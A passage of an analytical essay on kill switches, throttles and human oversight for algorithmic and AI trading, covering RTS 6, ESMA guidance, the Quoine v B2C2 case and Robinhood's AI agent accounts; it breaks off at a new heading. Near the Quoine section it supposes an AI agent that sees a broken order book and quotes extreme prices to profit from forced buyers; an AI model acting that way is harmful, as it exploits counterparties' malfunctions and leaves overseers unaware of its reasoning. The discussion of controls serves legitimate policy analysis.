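Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms, requires firms to have suitable trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, and test and monitor their systems (current wording in EUR-Lex, 2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard usually called RTS 6, sets out the details. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

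### What RTS 6 requires

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill functionality that can cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm sent each order and which trader, desk or client is responsible for it. With good records, it can cancel one program's orders in an emergency instead of having to cancel everything to be safe.

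According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button wired to every system it owns. One decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

The required pre-trade controls resemble the American ones. Firms must block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range, and cap the number of messages they send to a venue. They must also set market and credit risk limits based partly on their capital. A firm can send an order that a control has blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only after its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

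RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times. The system must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle like this could have helped Knight Capital, whose router made an average of 19,000 trades for each affected customer order in 45 minutes, or about seven a second. A cap of 1,000 trades per customer order would have stopped the router in less than two and a half minutes. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $24 million instead of $460 million.

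Once the program reaches the cap, the throttle keeps it off until a person decides to restart it. Without a throttle, a person would usually have to decide when to stop the program.

Whenever a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time. The monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

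The five-second limit applies only to the alert, and the people who receive it must act "as soon as possible". A faster alert would not have helped at Citigroup, where the monitoring system displayed 284 alerts in six seconds and nobody on the covering desk escalated them.

Firms must also be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time, including the exposure of each trader and client. Under the American rule, Goldman Sachs calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes.

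Before using a new or substantially updated algorithm, a firm must test it away from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. The firm then sets limits on the first live use, including limits on the number of securities, the size of positions and the number of venues. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

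Someone designated by senior management must review each material change to the live trading environment before it happens. The firm must record when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it involved. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check its installation. Two Sigma's employee allegedly changed the parameters of live models without approval. A dishonest employee might still evade these controls, but would have to falsify the record or get somebody else to approve the change.

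### When a computer's part in an order counts

In February 2026 ESMA published nonbinding guidance on how national regulators should supervise these rules (ESMA 2026). The guidance followed a review of firms' pre-trade controls, prompted by the 2022 crash that Citigroup's order caused. The review found that most firms had such controls but ran them in different ways and not always robustly.

Much of the guidance concerns which trading the rules cover. Under ESMA's definition, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, including whether to place it and how to manage it afterwards. Trading is not algorithmic if the computer only chooses the venue. The table applies this definition to some simple cases.

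| Arrangement | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| A program points out a cheap share, and a trader decides on an order and enters it by hand | No |
| A program proposes the share, price and quantity, and a trader approves | Yes |
| A trader chooses the share and quantity, and a program splits the order into child orders | Yes |
| A trader sets every detail, and a router only picks the exchange | No |
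| A router picks the exchange and also adjusts the price or quantity | Yes |

The second row is the most disputed. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading with "limited or no human intervention", so a firm could argue that orders approved by a trader fall outside the definition. ESMA rejects this argument. Orders are excluded only if a person determines all of their parameters.

This is a broad reading of the words "limited or no", but it is better than a narrow one, under which a firm could avoid the testing and monitoring rules by adding an "OK" button. Such a button doesn't ensure that a person checks the order. Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a $196 billion sale without noticing the total.

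RTS 6 exempts a program from its testing requirements if the program only chooses what to buy or sell and people carry out its orders without automation. The exemption does not apply if a person only approves an order that a machine then sends.

### Changes that call for new tests

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Changing how an algorithm sets prices is one example. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting after they change kill-switch logic, blocking thresholds or alert triggers, replace a data feed, or retrain a machine-learning component.

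Including the kill switch makes sense because firms rarely use it, so a fault could go unnoticed until an emergency. For example, if an edit left out one venue, a firm might not find out until the switch failed to cancel its orders there.

Retraining raises a different problem, because a model can change a lot through many small steps. Suppose a firm retrains a model every week, and each time the model's typical order grows by 2%. If the firm counts only changes above 5% as material, no single retraining will require a test. After a year the orders will be 2.8 times their original size:

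1.02^52 ≈ 2.80

ESMA warns firms about this kind of accumulation. One remedy is to compare each new version with the last version the firm tested instead of the previous week's. In this example, the total change would pass 5% in the third week.

Testing is also less conclusive for AI models that can respond differently to the same input. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in one order out of every 10,000, at random. A test of 1,000 orders would miss the mistake about 90% of the time, but an agent sending 10,000 orders a day would make it about once a day. A fixed program that passes a test will pass again under identical conditions, so its testers mainly need to find the right conditions, while testers of an AI agent also need to repeat the same conditions many times.

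ESMA expects compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how an algorithm works, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. It does not say what an adequate explanation of a large model would contain.

### Borrowed algorithms and clients' orders

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. ESMA expects the firm's contract with the supplier to let the firm monitor, suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm also counts as trading by algorithm and must comply with RTS 6.

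Responsibility is harder to exercise when the supplier can change the product. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, who come from finance, technology companies and universities, noted that firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A trading firm that relies on an outside AI model could therefore run a version it has never tested. To meet ESMA's expectations, it would need a contract that fixes the version or gives it time to test the next one.

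Firms that let clients trade electronically under the firm's identifier (direct electronic access) have duties similar to those of American brokers. Every client order must pass through controls that only the firm can adjust, even if the client has its own. The firm must vet clients in advance, reassess their controls every year and be able to cut off their orders. According to ESMA, the firm is solely responsible for the compliance of any client that is not an authorised investment firm.

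### What happens when someone presses the switch

Suppose a firm's program is buying €5 million of shares and selling index futures to protect the firm if the market falls. Partway through, a supervisor sees something odd and presses the kill switch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares already bought | €3 million | €3 million |
| Waiting orders to buy shares | €2 million | None |
| Futures already sold | €1 million | €1 million |
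| Waiting orders to sell futures | €2 million | None |
| Shares without a hedge | €2 million | €2 million |

The switch has done what Article 12 requires. The firm will not buy the last €2 million of shares, but it still owns €3 million of them. Only a third of that holding is hedged, and the switch has also cancelled the orders that would have completed the hedge. If the market falls by 5% before anyone sells more futures, the firm loses about €100,000 on the unhedged shares.

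The supervisor could have cancelled only the orders to buy shares. If the futures orders had then traded, the firm would have had €3 million of shares and a €3 million hedge. But the supervisor would have needed to know that the hedging part of the program worked, because if it were the faulty part, leaving its orders in the market would be the worst option. Cancelling everything doesn't require knowing which part is faulty, but it may leave the firm more exposed.

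Cancelling waiting orders does not necessarily stop a program from sending new ones. Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders. A separate part of RTS 6 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions left behind. Knight needed to disconnect its router. If it had only cancelled its waiting orders, the router would have carried on creating child orders from the same 212 customer orders.

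If Knight had stopped the router at 9:40, ten minutes after the opening, it would still have held nearly $1.5 billion of unwanted positions from trades already made, assuming they built up at their average rate. It would then have had to sell some shares and buy back others, with the risk that prices moved against it.

An order may also trade while the instruction to cancel it is on its way to the exchange. Completed trades stand unless the exchange cancels them under its own rules. Exchanges canceled many of Goldman's trades but very few of Knight's.

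Stopping an algorithm can also harm other traders. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly conditions, so ESMA recommends gradual procedures. But an emergency switch has to work immediately, and if a firm that posts many of the buy orders in a share withdraws them all, the share becomes harder to sell, as happened when market makers withdrew in 2010.

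MiFID II deals with part of the problem by requiring market makers to sign agreements with trading venues to keep quoting for a set share of trading hours. The duty does not apply in exceptional circumstances, which can include extreme volatility and system problems, so it is weakest when other traders most need someone to trade with.

### Who presses it, on what signal and how fast

RTS 6 does not specify who should press the kill switch. Firms must write a policy on its use, and their compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. During Knight's failure, the exchange reportedly had to call the firm several times. RTS 6 requires firms to make their monitoring staff available to regulators and trading venues at all times and to test the contact arrangements.

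The trader in charge of an algorithm usually understands it best, but may also have the strongest reason to keep it running. ESMA therefore expects the second monitor to be independent. The head of the trading desk does not qualify. Knight had relied on its technology staff, but an IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader.

RTS 6 also leaves each firm to choose the signal for intervening. ESMA asks for written procedures that set out what staff should do when, for example, a throttle stops an algorithm or warnings keep appearing. Staff might cancel one order, stop an algorithm in one market, stop it everywhere or use the kill functionality.

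A firm could take much of the judgement out of an emergency with a simple rule, such as telling staff to disconnect any program that has traded twice the quantity of its parent order, without waiting to find out why. A program does that only when something has gone wrong. Falling prices and high volume are poorer signals because they often have causes outside the firm. A firm that stopped trading at every sharp fall would often stop when its clients most needed it to trade.

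People would be less likely to hesitate to stop a program if they had written protection for doing so in good faith, but neither RTS 6 nor ESMA's guidance provides it. For faults as fast as Knight's, the automatic throttle is more dependable because it acts before anyone has to decide whether to stop the program.

### The Bank of England and switches for whole markets

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June that involving a person in every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She thinks existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

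Breeden says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thinks this could change quickly. Her main worry about trading is that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate AI agents in a market and find out which features of their design lead to herding.

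Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a matter for research and did not propose a design. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

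A switch that stopped all trading would work much like existing market-wide halts. One that stopped only AI agents would need a way to identify their orders. RTS 6 helps because it requires each firm to know which algorithm sent each order. But if an AI model produces only the trading signal and a conventional algorithm sends the order, a record that named only the conventional algorithm would not show the AI's part in the decision.

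Such a switch could also remove buyers. If AI agents provided half of the buy orders in a falling market, stopping all of them would halve the demand for shares while other people's stop-loss orders continued to arrive. To tell whether the switch would help, regulators would need to know whether the agents were, on balance, buying or selling. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Switching the agents off could also threaten that supply.

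Members of the AI Consortium raised another objection in February. They worried that a kill switch might stop a system that other services depend on, for example by blocking payments across the financial system. They also thought AI agents could shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. The Bank of England published these as members' views, not as its policy.

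The payments example is a good argument against one large switch, but a weaker one against switches in general. If a bank uses an AI agent to order its payments, it could stop the agent and have a simpler program send them in the order they arrived. This only works if the bank has kept the simpler program ready and tested it.

Some consortium members questioned whether AI trading poses new risks, given how long traders have used algorithms. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable and operate on a different scale. Knight's failure supports the sceptics to some extent, since ordinary code caused it and ordinary limits would have contained it. AI differs more from ordinary code in testing, where its unpredictability makes a passed test less reassuring.

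By June the members had moved towards limits set in advance. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month record that they observed that human approval is not always practical and discussed keeping agents' actions within clearly defined limits. One group proposed four steps for handling failures: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen beforehand to contain it. In a failure as fast as Knight's, the containment controls should be applied before the other steps.

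Members also thought that agents able to influence large numbers of consumers might need kill switches. If thousands of customers' agents moved savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon, no single customer would have done anything unusual, and no trading firm's kill switch would stop the transfers.

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own stop requirement. People must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias.

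| | Kill functionality in RTS 6 | Stop function in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | High-risk AI systems |
| Who must make it possible | The trading firm | Mainly the company that supplies the system |
| What it stops | Unexecuted orders | The AI system |
| Applies from | January 2018 | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act |

The high-risk rules were due to apply to those listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The rules for AI built into certain regulated products will follow in 2028. The amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

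The phrase "safe state" refers to the condition of things after the stop, which Article 12 of RTS 6 leaves out. For some systems a safe state is easy to describe. A bank that stops an AI system for assessing loan applications can leave the applications in a queue until an employee looks at them, though this delays decisions. For the program with €3 million of shares and a €1 million hedge, halting is not enough. A safe state might mean completing the hedge or selling the shares, and both require more trading just after the firm has lost confidence in its program.

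AI trading systems do not currently have to meet Article 14, because the Act does not class them as high-risk. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, so this could change. RTS 6 requires an investment firm whose AI model decides what to trade to be able to cancel the resulting orders, but the firm must decide for itself what to do with the positions that remain.

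## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A kill switch cannot undo a completed trade, but contract law sometimes can if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake. That rule assumes that people made the contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, programs had made 13 trades with each other at about 250 times the market price while no one involved was watching.

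### How ether came to cost ten bitcoin

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran a cryptocurrency exchange. By its own estimate, it also made about 98% of the market-making trades there, using a program that collected prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but overlooked the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because the setting for them was off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders.

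Quoine also lent ether to traders, including a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita. Its platform continually calculated what it would cost each borrower to buy back the ether at the prices on offer. If a trader owes 10 ether and the market price is 0.04 bitcoin each, buying them back should cost 0.4 bitcoin. But if only two ether are on offer at that price and the next eight cost 10 bitcoin each, the calculated cost jumps to 80.08 bitcoin and the trader appears ruined.

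On the night of 19 April the platform calculated that Pulsar and Tomita could no longer cover their loans. Without contacting them, it placed market orders to buy ether for them at the best available price. Like the stop order at $90, these orders had no price limit.

The best available price soon came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had added a fallback to keep it running if there were too few orders. In that case it would offer ether at 10 bitcoin each. He had first chosen a much higher price, then lowered it to 50 and later to 10. B2C2's program regularly posted such prices and other traders ignored them, as with the stub quotes of the 2010 flash crash.

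B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether the borrowers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one borrower, Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

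### Why the case turned on mistake

After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. Quoine had no comparable rule it could enforce. Its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". In March 2017 it had posted a risk statement on its website that reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had not given users enough notice for the statement to become part of their contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were invalid because the borrowers had bought by mistake.

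A seller who means to quote a price per piece might write "per pound" instead. If a buyer who knows the market notices the mistake and accepts anyway, a court can refuse to enforce the deal. Singapore law offers two kinds of relief. At common law, the contract is void, meaning it never took effect, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the side that benefited acted unconscionably.

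### The majority: look to the programmer

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that the borrowers had been mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. The programs set the prices exactly as people had designed them to, and a false belief about the circumstances of a deal does not make it void. An English case of 1871 had established that a buyer who wrongly believes oats are old must still pay for them, unless their age was part of the bargain.

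That might have been enough to decide the case, but the judges had left open whether equity could help with a wider class of mistakes, so they asked what B2C2 had known. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it followed fixed rules, they looked to the person who had decided how it would respond. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to profit from such mistakes.

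Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected to the trial court's similar approach because no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. The majority replied that foreseeing the type of mistake is enough. The majority also extended the period in which a programmer's knowledge counts up to the moment of the trade. If Boonen had learned of the fault on 18 April and left his program running to exploit it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

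The evidence favoured Boonen. The trial judge found that Boonen had wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions. Boonen thought a sale at 10 bitcoin unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He did not know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The judge called the choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

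Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor that night and ask what they would have agreed to. The majority called this "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to trade through programs, without knowing whether a contract would result or on what terms, and neither had bargained for a chance to review the contract.

However, the majority rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much, and had left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

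### Mance's dissent: look at the trade

Jonathan Mance agreed with the majority on most points, including that the borrowers had made no mistake about a term, so the contracts were not void at common law. He disagreed about equity, where he would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these trades. Such a trader would have thought that something had broken, and Boonen's e-mail showed that B2C2 had thought so too.

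Mance thought the majority's approach left out the most important evidence in an ordinary case of mistake, the state of the market when the contract was made. Boonen had described his fallback as a precaution for "unfathomable" events. No such event had occurred in the market, and he would have seen this almost at once through his firm's connections to 15 exchanges. Under the majority's test this made no difference, because in 2016 he could not have known that every future sale at 10 bitcoin would be an error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept the results of any malfunction.

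Lord Mance, who dissented, did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter. The same question would have arisen if a mouse had chewed through the cable to the pricing program and nobody had been at fault. He argued that it was unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall it had recognised as an error as soon as it saw it. He chose equity because it allows a court to protect outsiders, for example by refusing to undo the original sale if B2C2's program had resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

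| Situation | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The actual facts | Trades stand | Quoine can undo them |
| Boonen sets the price in order to catch broken systems | Relief possible, if the mistake is of a kind the law recognises | Relief likely |
| Boonen learns of the fault and leaves the program running to profit | Relief possible, on the same condition | Relief likely |
| A genuine market event explains the price | Trades stand | Trades stand |
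| An innocent third party has bought the bitcoin | Trades stand | A court may refuse relief |

Mance has the better argument on these facts, because nobody could mistake a price 250 times too high for an ordinary bargain. The majority's test also gives programmers a bad incentive, because a programmer who never considers when a fallback price might be accepted is safer than one who does.

His test would be much harder to apply to a price that was three times too high during a panic. On 6 May 2010, experienced market makers could not tell whether the prices they saw were errors. Reversing trades is also harder than he suggested. B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. No one relied on those sales in court, but a firm in that position would have to replace the bitcoin it had already sold, perhaps at a loss. Traders need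 to know quickly which trades will stand, and they can find out sooner from a published price threshold than from either test.

### What the statutes settle

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Section 14, as it appears in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The ordinary law governing the contract determines its terms.

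A US court would therefore probably start, as the Singapore judges did, by accepting that the programs could make a contract. Section 14 does not specify whose knowledge counts if something goes wrong. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program if the program gave no chance to correct it, but Pulsar and Tomita had made no such mistake.

The UN's trade law commission went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, which countries may enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. European regulators similarly hold a trading firm responsible for an algorithm it rents. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treats the system as a tool with no will of its own. Attribution identifies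 the person behind an action, while other law determines liability.

The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's intentions from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed, which is close to the Singapore majority's method. They dropped the idea because contract rules vary so much between countries, and left the question to judges.

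They did include an optional article on surprises. Under Article 8, one party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if two conditions hold:

- the other party could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it.

Pulsar would have a good case on the first condition, since the trial judge could well understand why an ordinary trader would not expect to pay such prices. The second condition depends on when B2C2's knowledge is tested, which Article 8 does not specify. B2C2 knew nothing at midnight but knew by 6.15. Article 8 produces Mance's result if the test is what B2C2 knew when it insisted on keeping the bitcoin, but the majority's result is more likely if the test is what it knew when the programs traded. Any agreement between the parties also overrides Article 8, so B2C2 could argue that the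 exchange's "irreversible" clause had already settled the matter.

### When nobody chose the price

Boonen had entered the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, so he was an obvious person to ask about it. In its trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court anticipated that the law would need to develop further for an AI system that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

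Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to keep offering ether for sale and to protect the firm if trading dried up, and the agent had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin itself. The company that trained the model knew nothing about Quoine's exchange, the employee who wrote the instruction never thought of that price, and the staff responsible for the agent were asleep. None of them knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept, so under the majority's test the sale would stand, even at 1,000 bitcoin. A firm that could predict less about its agent would therefore be more likely to keep its windfall.

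Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the technical protocols agents now use can show that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own registration system, which would tie each agent to a person or company. Registration would not settle this example, because the agent would clearly be B2C2's and the dispute would be about what anyone there knew.

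The majority accepted that a programmer might be held to what they ought to have foreseen, and that the type of mistake matters more than its details. A court could therefore ask whether a careful firm would have discovered in testing that its agent quoted wild prices whenever an exchange malfunctioned. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that, in negligence, an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. In equity, though, the court would still have to find that somebody had behaved unconscionably.

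Logs of an agent's reasoning also make it harder to decide whose knowledge counts. Suppose the agent had logged, "The order book looks broken, so quote high in case someone is forced to buy." If Boonen had written that, it would have been strong evidence against B2C2. If an employee read it and left the agent running to profit, the majority's rule about later knowledge would apply. If no one read it, no person at B2C2 would have known anything, so firms would have a reason to leave their logs unread, unless a court treated the failure to look as wilful blindness.

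Mance's test avoids this problem because it applies regardless of who or what chose the price. But the test needs a benchmark, such as the market price that ether had on 15 exchanges. Without one, an agent that negotiates a one-off software contract may agree to odd terms that no outsider could confidently call a mistake.

Later decisions and proposals have mostly looked for a responsible person rather than treating the AI as one. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha and colleagues note. In England, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos published a legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was drafted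 by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It deals mainly with harm outside contracts and does not bind courts.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the panel's position on false statements by AI. For deceit, a person must have known enough about the limits of what the system would say and intended others to act on it, or have been reckless about whether it was true. The Singapore majority similarly looked for a guilty mind behind the program. For negligence, the panel would look at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the false statement. Negligence works better for unpredictable systems, since a firm can be careless about an output that nobody foresaw in detail. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel also thought developers were more likely to be liable the more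 their systems could do without human input.

Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what will happen. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for this, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. If Quoine had properly added its "aberrant value" clause to its contracts, it might never have needed the law of mistake. But the party that writes the terms can also use them to shift risk onto the other, as a broker's disclaimer does.

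### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked instead whether people were really in control of what a machine did. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written largely with autonomous weapons in mind. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand both what it might do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it.

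A person who clicks "yes" without understanding may have no meaningful control. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so a designer may have a good deal of control even when absent.

B2C2's program does well on tracing because Boonen wrote it, knew that it would offer ether at 10 bitcoin if orders ran out, and could explain why. It does worse on tracking because he wanted protection against extraordinary market events, but the program could not tell such an event from a broken exchange. If it had compared Quoine's prices with those on other exchanges, it could have responded differently to the two.

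Quoine's platform fails tracking more clearly. A platform closes a borrower's position because the borrower may be unable to repay, and here that danger appeared only because Quoine's own orders had vanished. Tracing is harder to judge, because people at Quoine understood the passwords, the pricing program and the lending rules, but perhaps no one person understood how a password fault could lead through the other two to a forced purchase at 10 bitcoin.

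The two conditions roughly match the two judgments. The majority traced the trade back to Boonen and examined his state of mind, while Mance asked whether the trade made sense given traders' actual reasons for trading. The match is only rough because a court that finds people lacked control must still decide whether to enforce the contract.

Critics can object that "relevant reasons" leaves open the hardest choice, which is whose reasons count. B2C2 wanted to sell ether for as much as possible, and Pulsar wanted to pay as little as possible, so no program could respond to both. Trading needs a shared standard, such as a rule against profiting from obvious malfunctions, and the Singapore judges disagreed about that. The test also does not specify how responsive a system must be. For an AI agent that nobody fully understands, it may imply that nobody has meaningful control. That could be a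 good reason not to deploy the agent, but it does not help decide who pays after an accident.

A company might also satisfy tracing on paper, by training an employee and naming them as the person responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots faced a situation they had rarely practised. Accounts that focus on the pilots' errors can leave out how automation had shaped their skills and what they could see.

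No one was operating B2C2's program when it traded, so Boonen was the person most exposed to blame. Quoine accused him of designing his software to profit from other people's errors, and much of the trial concerned his state of mind, although Quoine's own system had failed. The courts cleared him. Whoever overlooked the pricing program during the password change might also have been easy to blame, but B2C2's claim was against the company. The case therefore shows the risk of a crumple zone more than an actual one, and suggests that making firms liable gives individuals some protection.

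Citigroup's case is closer to Elish's pattern, because the bank's public account put the 2022 crash down to one person's mistake.

The nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame, as Two Sigma's employee would be if he secretly altered its models as alleged. Elish drew on a few well-known accidents, which show that blame can be misplaced but not how often it is. Elish's metaphor also gives no way to divide responsibility between an operator, a designer and a firm. A fair division would depend on what the person could see, how long they had and what they had the authority to stop. Citigroup's trader had a $196 billion total on the screen and time to read it, so some blame is fair. If an AI agent woke an employee at midnight and gave them ten seconds to approve a price, they would have a much better excuse.

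## Brokerage accounts and payment cards opened to AI agents

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood opened share trading and credit card purchases to AI agents. A private investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account may write only a sentence of instructions and leave the rest to a model that another company trained, whereas B2C2 employed the man who wrote its trading program.

### Robinhood's agent account and card

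Robinhood customers choose an agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and connect it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside services. The agent gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there, according to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026). The customer is notified whenever the agent trades, can follow a live feed of its activity, and can disconnect the agent by tapping a button.

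For purchases, the agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls. The agent cannot see the customer's main card number. The customer can choose to approve each purchase individually and can delete the card at any time.

The deposit and the card's spending limit are aggregate limits that work even if the customer is asleep. The notifications are a form of human monitoring, so they help only if somebody reads them. Robinhood promises customers round-the-clock oversight of their agents, but warns on the same page that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. The disconnect button is a simple kill switch. It leaves the customer holding whatever the agent has bought, and Robinhood does not explain in the announcement what happens to pending orders.

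Watching the trades may not reveal a bad strategy either, because a bad strategy can do well at first. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, mentions a Reddit user who had ChatGPT manage a portfolio of shares in very small companies. The portfolio was at first nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500, but after 12 weeks it was about 24% behind.

The account puts much tighter limits on the funds an agent can trade with than on the data it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. Once the data reach the AI provider, the provider's terms govern their use.

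Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, mostly to experiment, The Information reported. Some seemed to use their agents for research rather than trading. By late September there were more than 150,000 accounts, according to Robinhood (2026). The comparison site Finder later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion of trades since the launch, or about $8,000 per account. Fewer than 1% of Robinhood customers have an agent account. Agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency.

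In September the company also announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that users can cap the size of each trade. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat an instruction on a schedule, including overnight.

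### Three levels of authority

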